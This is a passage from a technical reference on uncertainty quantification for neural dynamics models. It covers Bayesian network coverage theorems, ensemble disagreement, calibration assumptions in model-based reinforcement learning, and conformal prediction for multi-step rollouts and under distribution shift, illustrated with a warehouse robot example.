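The factor log³(n) is about 330 for 1,000 data points and 1,270 for 50,000, while the theorem's bound on r shrinks in proportion to n^(−β/(2β+d)). With β = 1 and one input, their product starts to fall only when n passes about 8,100. With β = 1 and six inputs, such as the warehouse robot's four state numbers and two wheel commands, it starts to fall only when n passes about 26 billion.

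Part of this factor comes from looseness in the proof, and a factor of log n was enough in simulations. Franssen and Szabó ran 1,000 trials for each of two test functions at each of four sample sizes from 1,000 to 50,000, using ordinary dense networks. When the 95% balls were enlarged by a factor of log n, coverage was between 93% and 100%. Without enlargement, they contained the truth in none of the 8,000 trials. For one of the functions, the posterior mean's average distance from the truth grew from 2.4 times the reported size of the ball at 1,000 data points to 3.8 times at 50,000.

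Even a tight version of the theorem wouldn't give a usable one-step set at a given state, because it measures distance in the L2 norm, the root mean square error over all inputs. A ball with a radius of 1 cm can contain a function that is wrong by 10 cm on 1% of the floor, and a planner that searches for promising paths may well find that 1%. Franssen and Szabó also simulated bands meant to contain the true function at every input at once. With the factor log n, these bands succeeded in about 95% to 100% of trials, but the theorem doesn't extend to them.

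Practitioners commonly depart further from the theorem by using the same data to learn the last hidden layer and to compute the posterior. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) studies such a model, which also uses an approximate posterior, and explains how it differs from the setting of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

Bieringer and colleagues treat all the weights as random and use a Gibbs posterior, which weights the prior by exp(−λR), where R is the average squared error on the data and λ sets how strongly the data count. They call coverage for Bayesian networks a "longstanding open problem". The obstacle they describe is that networks with very different weights can compute the same function, even though networks with similar weights compute similar functions. A proof about distances between weights therefore doesn't carry over to distances between functions.

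For networks with one hidden layer, they solve this by computing the radius from the weights. They choose a point without looking at the data and find the distance from it within which 95% of the posterior's weights lie. They convert that distance into a bound on the difference between functions and multiply it by log n. For large n, an L2 ball of this radius around the posterior mean contains the true function with at least the stated probability.

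The drawback is that the ball with the coverage guarantee may be too large to rule out much. Bieringer and colleagues prove that the ordinary credible ball shrinks at nearly the best possible rate, but their coverage guarantee is for the other, larger ball. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the function, so the exact posterior is spread over every reordering, and the ball's radius in weight space has to be large enough to reach most of them. Their simulation of coverage doesn't test this problem, because it used a linear model with two parameters. Every credible set in it contained the truth in all 100 runs.

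More recent theorems mostly concern contraction, the rate at which the posterior concentrates around the truth. *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction* (Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel, 2026) proves a nearly optimal rate for networks with one hidden layer. Unlike earlier results, it doesn't need a prior that changes with the amount of data or the smoothness of the truth. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) bounds prediction risk using the size of the smallest network that can represent the truth, however large the network in use. These results help explain why large Bayesian networks can predict well, but they don't establish coverage, because contraction rates ignore constant factors. For example, a posterior centred 5 cm from the truth with a radius of 1 cm, both halving whenever the data increase tenfold, contracts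 at a good rate but never covers the truth.

### What ensemble disagreement measures

Deep ensembles have even less theory behind them. The members usually share the same architecture and training data, as in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022), and differ only in their random initial weights and the random batches used at each training step. Disagreement among them therefore estimates how much the prediction depends on those two random choices.

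At any state, a member's error is the sum of a part that all members share and a part of its own. The spread estimates the typical size of the individual part. It doesn't measure the shared part, because that part moves every prediction by the same amount. Shared error comes from noise in the common data set, regions the data don't cover, the limits of the architecture, and inputs that every member lacks, such as the weight of the load. Training each member on a different resample of the data would make the spread reflect some of the noise, but not the error from a missing input.

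Suppose five ensemble members have independent, normally distributed individual errors. With no shared error, the truth lies between the lowest and highest predictions 94% of the time. This falls to 58% if the shared error is one standard deviation of the individual errors, and to 3% if it is 2.5 standard deviations. Averaging over more members reduces the effect of the individual errors but not the shared error.

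Lee, Xiao and colleagues showed in 2019 that as a network's width tends to infinity, training it on squared error with small gradient steps makes it behave like a model that is linear in its weights. Across random initialisations, its predictions then follow a Gaussian process whose mean and variance come from kernels that the architecture determines. That variance generally doesn't match any Bayesian posterior. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh corrected this in 2020 by adding a different random function to each ensemble member before training, so that infinitely wide members are draws from a Gaussian process posterior.

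The infinite-width limit requires a particular scaling of the initial weights and leaves the hidden features essentially unchanged from initialisation, whereas networks of practical size learn their features. Even if a real ensemble matched the limit, a coverage guarantee would still need a bound B on the norm of the true dynamics, measured with the network's own kernel.

### The well-calibrated model in reinforcement learning

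The theory of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a world model and plans with it, handles this gap by assuming the missing result. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, define an "all-time calibrated" model as a sequence of means μₙ, uncertainties σₙ and factors βₙ, one for each episode n, such that

|f(z) − μₙ(z)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(z)

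for every input z, every component of the state and every episode at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Despite the name, this is a coverage guarantee, and a very strong one. It is the kernel bound of the previous section with its proof removed.

For Gaussian processes, calibration follows from a bound on the RKHS norm. Sukhija and colleagues assume it for Bayesian networks, and say that calibration methods are often used and perform very well in practice. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause made the same assumption earlier, in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They warn that the uncertainty of an uncalibrated model "will not provably guide exploration", and they point to a method for recalibrating the one-step predictions of networks.

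Recent papers still rely on the calibration assumption. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza et al., 2025) proves its theorems for Gaussian processes and states that the guarantees can be extended to well-calibrated Bayesian networks. Its experiments go well beyond what Gaussian processes usually handle, including control from images and a radio-controlled car that learned a parking manoeuvre in 20 real attempts. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) calls the assumption "very common" and again refers to recalibration for networks. It presents its algorithm as provably robust, compatible with deep networks and deployable in safety-critical settings, but when the model is a network, the proof holds only if the calibration assumption is true.

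Recalibration adjusts stated probabilities to match observed frequencies on held-out data, but they match only on average over the states in those data. Recalibration therefore can't ensure that the definition's condition holds at every state and action, or that it keeps holding as the agent changes its policy between episodes, and the definition requires both.

If σ is positive everywhere and the errors are bounded, some β is large enough for βσ to cover the error. But the algorithm of Curi and colleagues takes β as an input, so the user has to know a valid value. Choosing a very large β to be safe weakens the guarantee, because the bound that Ganguly and colleagues prove on lost reward contains β raised to the power of the horizon H. With a horizon of 20 steps, doubling β makes the bound about a million times larger. If all members of an ensemble agree on a wrong answer, σ is zero while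 the error is not, so no value of β is large enough.

Luo and Ma show how much a verifier could do with a model that met the definition. A barrier certificate is a function h of the state that is negative at every unsafe state and at least zero at the start. The verifier checks that from any state where h is at least zero, h is also at least zero at every next state in the model's one-step uncertainty set. If those sets always contain the true next state, the system stays safe for an unlimited number of steps, and the verifier doesn't have to track compounding error.

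Luo and Ma call it "a challenging open question" to obtain a model that is theoretically well calibrated, especially when the data shift. In their experiments, they approximate the uncertainty set with the ensemble members' mean predictions, a finite set of points that contains the true next state only if some member predicts it exactly. Their method still had no safety violations during training on four simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks with two to four state dimensions, while every baseline had many. In higher dimensions, they found it harder to learn a model that was accurate and calibrated enough, even on the training distribution.

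## Theorems for conformal prediction over a multi-step rollout

The theorems for Bayesian networks and ensembles depend on properties of the network that engineers usually can't check. Conformal prediction requires only that the next case be exchangeable with the held-out calibration data. Its guarantee doesn't cover outcomes that arise differently from the held-out ones.

### The split conformal procedure and its proof

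Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the most common version, split conformal prediction. For a permitted failure rate α, it has four steps:

1. Train the network on one part of the data.
2. For each of the n cases in the other part, compute a nonconformity score, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual next state.
3. Sort the n scores and let q be the score in position k, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
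4. For a new case, the region contains every outcome with a score of at most q. With distance as the score, this is a ball of radius q around the prediction.

The proof uses the rank of the new case's score among all n + 1 scores. If the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, their scores are too, because the network is already fixed. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The new score is at most q exactly when its rank is at most k, which has probability k/(n + 1). Since k is at least (1 − α)(n + 1), this probability is at least 1 − α, and ties can only increase it.

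With 99 calibration cases and α = 5%, k is 95 and the coverage is exactly 95%. The argument doesn't involve the network's accuracy, the number of state variables or the shape of the error distribution. A network that always predicted the centre of the warehouse would still get a valid region, but the region would be many metres wide.

The choice of score determines how useful the region is, and Angelopoulos and colleagues consider it the most important decision in applying the method. For example, engineers can divide the error by the spread of an ensemble's predictions, so that the region widens where the members disagree. The coverage guarantee holds even if the spread is a poor measure of uncertainty.

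If k is larger than n, no score is in position k, so the region has to include every outcome. Avoiding this at 95% coverage requires at least 19 calibration cases, and with exactly 19 the radius is the largest error among them. The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. If the cases are independent, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9^19) that all 19 errors fall below the 90th percentile, which makes the true coverage less than 90%. With 399 cases, the probability of such low coverage is less than one in a thousand.

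### Whole trajectories as units

Whole runs can be exchangeable even though the successive steps within a run are not. *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Time Series Forecasting* (Sun and Yu, 2022) assumes that trajectories are independent of each other, while steps within a trajectory may depend on each other to any degree. The rank argument then applies with each trajectory as one data point. For the robot, a data point consists of a start state, the path chosen by the planner, the network's 20-step rollout and the robot's actual motion. A set of 399 runs therefore provides only 399 data points, although it contains 7,980 transitions.

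Because the unit includes the planner, the guarantee can still hold when the planner optimises over paths. In the earlier example with 100 candidate paths, a region that covered 95% of the candidates missed the chosen one about 92% of the time. If engineers instead measure errors only on paths the planner chose, the scores already reflect its bias towards paths with overestimated clearances, so the 95% coverage applies to chosen paths.

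The planner must then stay the same, so it cannot use the new radius to choose paths. Weighting the calibration data or adapting the radius online can relax this condition under further assumptions.

### Covering all 20 steps at once

Calibrating a separate 95% region for each step doesn't guarantee 95% joint coverage. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka, 2026) calibrated each step of a five-step simulation separately at 97.5%. The regions contained the whole path in only 88.7% of runs, because different runs missed at different steps.

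*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) describes one remedy, allowing each of H steps a failure rate of α/H. The chance that any step fails is then at most α, however the errors depend on each other. For 20 steps at 95% joint coverage, each step may fail 0.25% of the time, so its region needs at least 0.9975/0.0025 = 399 calibration trajectories.

The alternative is to score each trajectory by its largest error over the horizon. Each trajectory then has one score, so the ordinary 5% failure rate applies and 19 trajectories are enough. With 399 trajectories, the radius is the 380th smallest score, so the 19 worst trajectories don't affect its size. Budget splitting with 399 trajectories has to set the radius at each step to the largest error at that step.

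Using a single maximum score is also inefficient, because it gives the first step the same radius as the last. Suppose a run's error at step t is t times a rate that varies between runs, and 95% of runs have a rate of at most 2 cm per step. Over a 20-step rollout, the maximum score gives a radius of 40 cm at every step, although 2 cm would be enough at step 1.

Cleaveland, Lee, Pappas and Lindemann addressed this in 2024 by multiplying each step's error by a weight before taking the maximum. An optimiser picks weights that make the regions small. In this example it would weight step t in proportion to 1/t, and the radius would grow from 2 cm to 40 cm. The weights have to come from a separate set of runs. If the optimiser fitted them to the runs that determine q, those runs would tend to have lower scores than a new run, and the scores would no longer be exchangeable.

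Sun and Yu use a copula, a function that describes how several quantities depend on each other after each is converted to a percentile. They estimate the distribution of errors at each step from one subset of the calibration runs. They then convert the errors in a second subset to percentiles and search for a percentile limit for each of the 20 steps, such that all 20 limits hold in at least 95% of runs, with a small correction. Limits near the 95th percentile are enough if large errors tend to occur in the same runs, but equal limits would have to be at about the 99.7th percentile if errors at different steps are independent.

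Sun and Yu state a theorem that any limits passing this check have joint coverage in finite samples. That can't be true in general, because the search fits 20 limits to the same runs it uses for the check. Suppose the first subset is very large, the second has 19 runs, and errors at different steps are independent. The limits must then exceed all 19 errors at every step, and the search picks the smallest limits that do. A new run stays within each limit with probability 95%, but within all 20 with probability 36%. The problem should be small when runs greatly outnumber steps, and Sun and Yu report that performance deteriorates when either subset is too small. Using the first subset to fix the relative sizes of the limits, and the second only to set a common scale, would avoid the problem.

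The table compares the methods on the example with steadily growing errors. Calibration data is assumed to be plentiful, and the drift, which can go to either side, is assumed to have a normally distributed rate.

| Method | Radius at step 1 | Radius at step 20 | Minimum number of calibration runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split budget | 3.1 cm | 62 cm | 399 |
| Single maximum | 40 cm | 40 cm | 19 |
| Weighted maximum | 2 cm | 40 cm | 19, plus runs for choosing the weights |
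| Copula | 2 cm | 40 cm | More than 19 in general, plus runs for the error distributions |

Budget splitting does badly here because the same runs have large errors at every step, so its true joint coverage is 99.75%. If errors were independent across steps, joint coverage would be 95.1%, close to the target. Rollout errors usually persist from one step to the next, which favours the other methods.

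### One long trajectory

A robot that runs all day without a reset produces only one trajectory, so the argument about whole runs no longer helps. The remaining guarantees depend on how quickly the influence of the past fades. The β-mixing coefficient β(τ) measures this by comparing the past with the future more than τ steps later. It is the largest error that treating the two as independent could cause in the probability of any event. A process is β-mixing if β(τ) falls to zero as τ grows.

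Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, proved that split conformal prediction keeps nearly its usual coverage on β-mixing processes that are stationary, meaning their statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. Coverage falls by roughly √(τ/n) plus a multiple of β(τ), for the best choice of τ. Zheng and Proutiere (2024), in *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data*, found a similar loss for Markov chains, √(t ln n/n), where t is the mixing time, the number of steps the chain needs to come close to its long-run distribution. Keeping only calibration points at regular intervals reduces the loss to about t/(n ln n).

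These results still didn't explain why the unmodified method works so well in practice. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, simulated noise with a memory of t steps and saw a loss of coverage roughly proportional to t/n, which is much smaller than the square root when n is large. They then proved a bound of this kind. If a pretrained network predicts from the current input and the m observations before it, coverage is at least

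1 − α − min over τ of [ (τ + m)/(n − m + 1) + 2β(τ) ].

The proof adapts the rank argument to dependent scores. If we delete τ scores from the series, we can swap the two remaining blocks so that any chosen calibration score comes last. If dependence fades within τ steps, the resulting series has almost the same distribution as one that ends with the new score. The new score therefore behaves almost like one picked at random from the series. Deleting τ scores moves any rank by at most τ places, which lowers the guaranteed coverage by about τ/n.

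The sharper bound can make a large difference. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) gives a bound on β(τ) for a model with normal noise and a fixed correlation between neighbouring steps. For a correlation of 0.9, the bound on β(τ) is about 1.15 × 0.9^τ. For m = 0, the loss in coverage is then at most about 0.8 percentage points with 10,000 calibration steps (about 17 minutes of driving) and about 6 points with 1,000 steps. The square-root rate would give about 8 points at 10,000 steps, before constants and logarithms.

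Barber and Pananjady also show that their bound can't be improved much. For some stationary processes, the loss of coverage is at least (1 − α)/4 times the bound, or about a quarter of it at 95% coverage. Their result also suggests that thinning is less necessary than the earlier bound implied. For a Markov chain whose dependence on its past decays exponentially, the new bound for unthinned data is of order t ln n/n. With a mixing time of t = 20 and n = 10,000 steps, this is about 2 percentage points, compared with 14 under the earlier bound, ignoring constants in both.

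The bound applies to a network trained on separate data. If the training data come from the same trajectory, the loss in coverage has extra terms, because the first calibration scores may depend on the data just before them. The coverage is still an average over all possible histories. If the robot has just made several large errors on wet tile, its next error is likely to be large too, and coverage may then be far below 95%.

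### Calibrating on the long-run distribution

Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues calibrate for a system that has settled into its long-run behaviour. They draw calibration states independently from an invariant measure, which is a distribution over states that the dynamics leave unchanged from one step to the next. They then observe one transition from each state and apply split conformal prediction. If the system also starts from the invariant measure, its state has the same distribution at every later time. The one-step region therefore has its stated coverage at each fixed time, even though successive states are dependent.

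They extend this to a rollout with the compounding bound from the start of this reference. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the network and q the calibrated one-step radius. After each step, the rollout's error is at most L times the previous error plus the network's one-step error at the robot's true state. Each one-step error exceeds q with probability at most α, so all H of them are at most q with probability at least 1 − Hα. In that case, the compounding bound holds at every step with q in place of ε.

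This fixes a weakness of the original bound, which assumed that the one-step error stays below ε everywhere the rollout goes. Here the error must stay below q only along the robot's true path, and calibration gives a probability that it does. Engineers need a Lipschitz constant only for the network, where they can enforce or compute a limit, and not for the real dynamics.

Joint coverage of 95% over 20 steps again requires a failure rate of 0.25% per step and at least 399 calibration cases, but each case is now a single transition instead of a 20-step run. The radius still grows over the rollout as quickly as in the original bound.

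In the five-step simulation, this method's tube had an average radius of 0.39 and contained 89.1% of paths. A tube built from the maximum score had an average radius of 3.01 and contained 97.5%. The comparison is uneven because the guaranteed joint coverage was only 87.5% for the first tube and 97.5% for the second.

The test system probably explains most of the difference in size. It receives a jolt of size 3 on 2.2% of steps, just under the permitted 2.5%, so the one-step radius can usually be too small to cover jolts. About 11% of five-step paths contain a jolt, which matches the 10.9% of paths that left the tube. The maximum-score tube has to be wide enough to cover most jolts. For verification, the jolts are probably the most important feature of this system.

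Coverage in the same simulation depended on the source of the calibration data. With a one-step target of 97.5%, independent draws from the invariant measure gave 97.5% coverage. Consecutive transitions from one long trajectory gave 92.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 7 points between repetitions. The mixing bounds give no useful guarantee here, because part of the system rotates at a fixed rate, so its phase never becomes independent of its starting value. A short trajectory that started outside the long-run regime gave 81.5%.

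In practice, the invariant measure is rarely known exactly, and even the simulation approximated it with a long run. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues do not establish how much this approximation reduces coverage. They also warn that a new control policy can change the invariant measure and invalidate the calibration.

### Coverage at every state

All the guarantees so far average over states. Conditional coverage, which means 95% coverage at each state separately, would be more useful for verification. Lei and Wasserman proved in 2014, after related work by Vovk, that this is impossible in a useful form without assumptions about the data. When the state is continuous and outcomes are unbounded, any method that achieves conditional coverage of 1 − α with finite data for every distribution produces regions with infinite expected length at almost every state, even when the true system is simple.

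The proof starts with a tiny patch of floor around a given state. Suppose the calibration data almost certainly contain no visit to the patch, and that in an alternative world the robot always ends up at some arbitrary outcome y from there. The data look the same in both worlds, so the method produces the same region. To be valid in the alternative world, that region must contain y with probability nearly 1 − α, approaching 1 − α as the patch shrinks. Because this holds for every y, and the expected length is the sum of these probabilities over all possible outcomes, the expected length is infinite when outcomes are unbounded. In a warehouse, where outcomes are bounded, a 95% region must include, on average, at least 95% of the possible range.

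This result does not apply to groups that make up a positive share of the data. Engineers can calibrate wet-tile runs separately if they have at least 19 of them, which takes about 190 runs in total if one run in ten is on wet tile. Separate calibration fixes the earlier example, in which marginal coverage was 95% but coverage on wet tile was 50%, but it works only for groups that engineers can identify before the robot moves.

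He and Yang show what is possible with stronger assumptions. From one stationary series, they build a joint region for all H future steps. Each step's squared error is divided by the recent average squared error at the same horizon, and the mean of these ratios is the score. They then take a weighted quantile of past scores, with more weight on times when the inputs were similar to the current ones. For almost every input, joint coverage given that input differs from 1 − α by at most

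C × [ n^(−ζ/(2ζ+d)) + √(D/n) ].

Here d is the number of inputs, n is the number of usable scores, and D + 1 is the number of successive observations that contribute to each score. The exponent ζ, at most 1, describes how smoothly the score's distribution changes with the input. According to Oliveira and colleagues, Chernozhukov and colleagues had already proved that coverage at individual inputs is achievable in the limit of unlimited data, if the method can learn the distribution of outcomes given the input. He and Yang's bound gives an explicit rate and applies to a whole multi-step path from one dependent series. He and Yang also prove that, over all scoring rules with a given D, no method can achieve a better rate for average disagreement with the ideal region.

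The theorem assumes that the process is stationary and that β(τ) falls faster than 1/τ². It also assumes that the inputs lie in a bounded region and that their probability density stays above some positive constant everywhere in that region. Finally, the distribution of scores must change smoothly with the inputs. This last assumption may fail, for example, where dry concrete meets wet tile.

The constant C is unknown and can vary with the input, so the formula gives a rate of improvement, not a guaranteed percentage. For a robot with four inputs, 10,000 recorded steps, a 20-step horizon and errors averaged over 100 steps, the expression in brackets is about 0.33 when ζ = 1, so the bound is informative only if C is small. Halving the first term takes 64 times as much data.

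Results were more encouraging in one-step simulations with two inputs, where the noise varied with the inputs and the target coverage was 90%. A method that adjusts its level after each miss had 90% coverage overall, but its coverage ranged from 71% to 99.5% across the four quarters of the input space. The method of He and Yang had between 89% and 90% coverage in every quarter, with narrower intervals on average.

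Their joint region is less convenient for a verifier because it bounds the average of the scaled squared errors over the horizon, rather than the error at each step. Over 20 steps, if the other 19 errors are zero, a single scaled error can be √20, or about 4.5, times as large as it could be if all the errors were equal. A tube that contains the whole region has to be wide enough for that larger error at every step.

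### From trajectories to transition functions

The conformal theorem gives a region for trajectories drawn in the same way as the calibration trajectories, not a set of transition functions. Suppose two robots behave identically in the aisles that the current policy uses, but one skids everywhere else. A verifier can't use the tube to determine which robot it is checking. More runs under the same policy make the radius more precise but don't reveal the difference.

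A set that contains the true transition function must be correct at every state and action, including actions the policy never takes. Without assumptions about the dynamics, the impossibility result rules out even 95% coverage at each input separately. Kernel theorems assume the norm limit B, and He and Yang assume smoothness and a positive density of data.

Adding the motor command to He and Yang's inputs doesn't remove the difficulty. If the policy always picks the same command in a given state, the joint distribution of states and commands has no density, and the theorem doesn't apply. Random exploration could give it a density, but with six inputs (four state numbers and two wheel commands), halving the first error term takes 256 times as much data.

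## Theorems for conformal prediction when the data distribution shifts

Exchangeability fails when a robot moves to a wetter building, wears down a tyre or starts following a new policy. Several methods keep part of the conformal guarantee in such cases. Each replaces exchangeability with other information about the shift, or gives a weaker guarantee.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Suppose 10% of runs were on wet tile in the old building and 50% are in the new one. The region from the earlier example contained every path on dry concrete and half of those on wet tile, so its coverage drops from 95% to 75%. The old data include wet runs, but too few. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this by weighting each calibration score by a likelihood ratio w, the probability of its input in the new setting divided by its probability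 in the old one. A wet run gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a dry run gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The radius is then the smallest one such that the calibration runs with scores up to it carry at least 95% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new run, whose unknown score is treated as infinite.

If the weights are exact, marginal coverage in the new building is at least 95% in finite samples. The method corrects only for covariate shift, not for a change in the dynamics such as a worn tyre. Every input that can occur in the new building must also have been possible in the old one, so reweighting runs from a building that never had ice cannot account for ice in the new one.

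Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of the original test points but only 82.2% after resampling that favoured certain inputs. With exact weights, coverage rose to 90.8%, though it varied more between splits because a few heavily weighted points had a large influence. A common rule of thumb for measuring this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². By this measure, 399 runs from the old building are equivalent to about 144 from the new one.

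### A new policy over 20 steps

The same correction works for a change of policy if each data point is a whole trajectory. As Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, write it, the probability of a trajectory is a product over steps. Each step contributes the probability that the policy picks the command and the probability that the environment responds as it did. Dividing the product for the new policy by the product for the old one cancels the environment's part and leaves

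w = [π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_H|s_H)/π_old(a_H|s_H)].

Engineers who know both policies can therefore compute w exactly without knowing the dynamics. The old policy must give some probability to every command the new one might choose. A planner that always picks the best command usually fails this condition.

Weighting by the product w requires a lot of data. Under the old policy w averages 1, so n trajectories have an effective sample size of about n divided by the second moment of w, which is the average of w². If each step's ratio has a second moment of 1.2, whatever happened before, then the second moment of w over 20 steps is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and 1,000 trajectories have an effective sample size of about 26. Over 40 steps, their effective sample size is less than one.

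A second moment of 1.2 corresponds to a fairly modest change, such as when the old policy chooses between two commands with equal probability and the new one picks the first command 72% of the time. A new trajectory that uses the first command at all 20 steps has a weight of about 1,600, while the 1,000 calibration trajectories together weigh about 1,000. Because the new trajectory's own unknown score has more than 5% of the total weight, its 95% region has to include every outcome. About 15% of trajectories under the new policy have weights large enough to cause this.

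Most work on policy changes addresses a smaller problem, off-policy evaluation, which is predicting a new policy's return (total reward) from data recorded under an old one. Foffano and colleagues weight each calibration trajectory by how much more likely its return is under the new policy than under the old one, given the same starting state. This amounts to averaging w over all trajectories with that start and return, which makes the weights less variable. However, the averages depend on the unknown dynamics, so they have to be estimated. If ŵ is the estimated weight, coverage is at least 1 − α − ½E|ŵ − w|, with the expectation taken under the old policy. Engineers can't compute the last term because they don't know the true w.

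*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) selects data instead of estimating such weights. For each recorded decision, the method draws an action with probabilities proportional to π_new/π_old and keeps the record if the two actions match. Suppose the old policy takes 80% of corners fast and the new one takes 50% fast. The method then draws "fast" 20% of the time, and the sample it keeps is half fast and half slow. Drawing from the new policy itself would leave a sample with 80% fast corners. Further weights correct for matches being more common in some states than in others. The coverage guarantee holds in finite samples if engineers know the old policy, and otherwise only asymptotically.

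In this example, 32% of single decisions survive the selection, but only about one in eight billion trajectories would survive if they had to match at all 20 steps. An interval for the return is also not enough for a verifier, because a high total reward doesn't rule out a collision along the way.

### Fixed weights and total variation

For a slowly wearing tyre, engineers can't write down a likelihood ratio at all. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let them choose fixed weights between 0 and 1, for example with more weight on recent runs, and bound the coverage this can lose. The bound uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For independent runs, coverage is at least

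1 − α − 2 × Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration run i and the new run. For dependent runs, the general bound replaces 2dᵢ with a different distance. It compares the distribution of the whole sequence of scores with its distribution after run i and the new run swap places. If the swap is hard to detect, the new score behaves much like score i.

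Suppose wear changes the distribution by at most 0.001 in total variation with every run, so that a run from k runs ago is at a distance of at most 0.001k. With 399 equally weighted runs, the bound allows a coverage loss of 40 percentage points. If a run from k runs ago gets a weight of 0.96^k, the loss is at most 4.8 points, but the effective sample size falls to about 49. The weights can't decay much faster, because with a base below 0.95 the new run has more than 5% of the total weight, and a 95% region has to include everything.

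These weights do not reduce coverage if the data are exchangeable. In a test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of Barber and colleagues' method stayed near it.

The figure of 0.001 was an assumption. The distances dᵢ depend on the distribution of the next run, and engineers rarely have data from it. Even 200 runs after the shift may not be enough to estimate the distances, because a new fault that affects 0.5% of runs has a 37% chance of appearing in none of them. With plenty of new runs, engineers could calibrate on those instead. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that anyone using the method implicitly assumes the weighted sum is small. They suggest the method for cases where people know roughly how the data drift, even if they can't quantify the drift.

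A change between two known policies is an exception. In the two-command example, engineers can calculate that the distributions over 20-command sequences are 0.71 apart. No event's probability can change by more than that, so an unweighted 95% region calibrated on independent runs is guaranteed at least 24% coverage under the new policy, a bound too low to be of much use.

### Adjusting the region after each miss

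Another approach assumes nothing about the shift and reacts to mistakes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, build the region at step t with an adjustable failure rate α(t) and update it once the outcome is known:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here α is the target failure rate, γ is a step size, and err(t) is 1 if the region missed the true outcome and 0 if it didn't. A miss lowers α(t), which widens the next region, and a hit raises α(t) slightly.

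The long-run guarantee follows from two observations. First, α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When it is below 0, the region includes every outcome, so a miss is impossible and the next update raises it. When it is above 1, the region is empty, so a miss is certain and the next update lowers it. No single update is as large as γ. Second, adding up the updates over T steps gives

α(T+1) − α(1) = γ × (Tα − number of misses).

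Because α(T+1) can't leave its range, the left side is at most max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ in size. Dividing by Tγ gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ).

With γ = 0.01 and a starting value of 0.1, the gap is at most 0.091 after 1,000 steps and 0.0091 after 10,000. If the target failure rate is 10%, the robot's regions miss between 0.9% and 19.1% of the time over the first 100 seconds, and between 9.1% and 10.9% over the first 17 minutes. These bounds hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one picked by an adversary who sees each region before choosing the outcome.

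But this is only long-run coverage, which doesn't guarantee coverage at any particular step. For example, one could meet a 90% target without any model by predicting the whole warehouse nine times out of ten and an empty region the tenth time.

The robot is in danger when conditions suddenly get worse. On a long stretch of dry concrete, the regions shrink until they miss about 10% of the time, so they are too small when the robot reaches wet tile. If α(t) is 0.1 at that moment, the regions can miss 12 times in a row before α(t) falls below zero. Those 12 steps take 1.2 seconds, which is long enough to hit a shelf. For about the next eight steps, the region is the whole warehouse, so the planner can't find a plan that is safe throughout it. Later hits can restore the average miss rate even after a collision.

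A larger γ speeds up the reaction. With γ = 0.1, two misses are enough to produce an unlimited region, even if they happen by chance on dry concrete. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict stock-market volatility. Out of 12 stocks, they picked four on which a fixed α clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method kept coverage near 90% over two-year windows on all 12, but an average over that long a window could stay near 90% even if coverage was very poor for a week.

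### Feedback that arrives late

The update depends on whether the last region contained the outcome, but the outcome of a 20-step forecast arrives only 20 steps later. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that a delay of τ steps splits the update into τ interleaved sequences, each updated only once every τ steps. The robot would have 20 sequences, each updated every two seconds.

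Applying the long-run bound to each sequence makes the guaranteed gap 20 times as large. It is 1.82 after 1,000 steps, which is uninformative, and 0.18 after 10,000. It reaches 0.018 after 100,000 steps, or nearly three hours of driving. A run of misses can also last much longer. If all 20 sequences are at 0.1, each can miss 12 times before its region becomes unlimited, so the robot could go 240 steps, or 24 seconds, without a hit.

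The feedback may also come too late to be useful. If the robot crosses a wet patch in one second, the misses there widen only the regions that apply two seconds later, when the robot is back on dry concrete. El Halabi and Brandt study the ratio between the delay and the time over which errors stay correlated. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when the correlation faded steadily, but less well when the errors' variance changed over time or the system switched between regimes.

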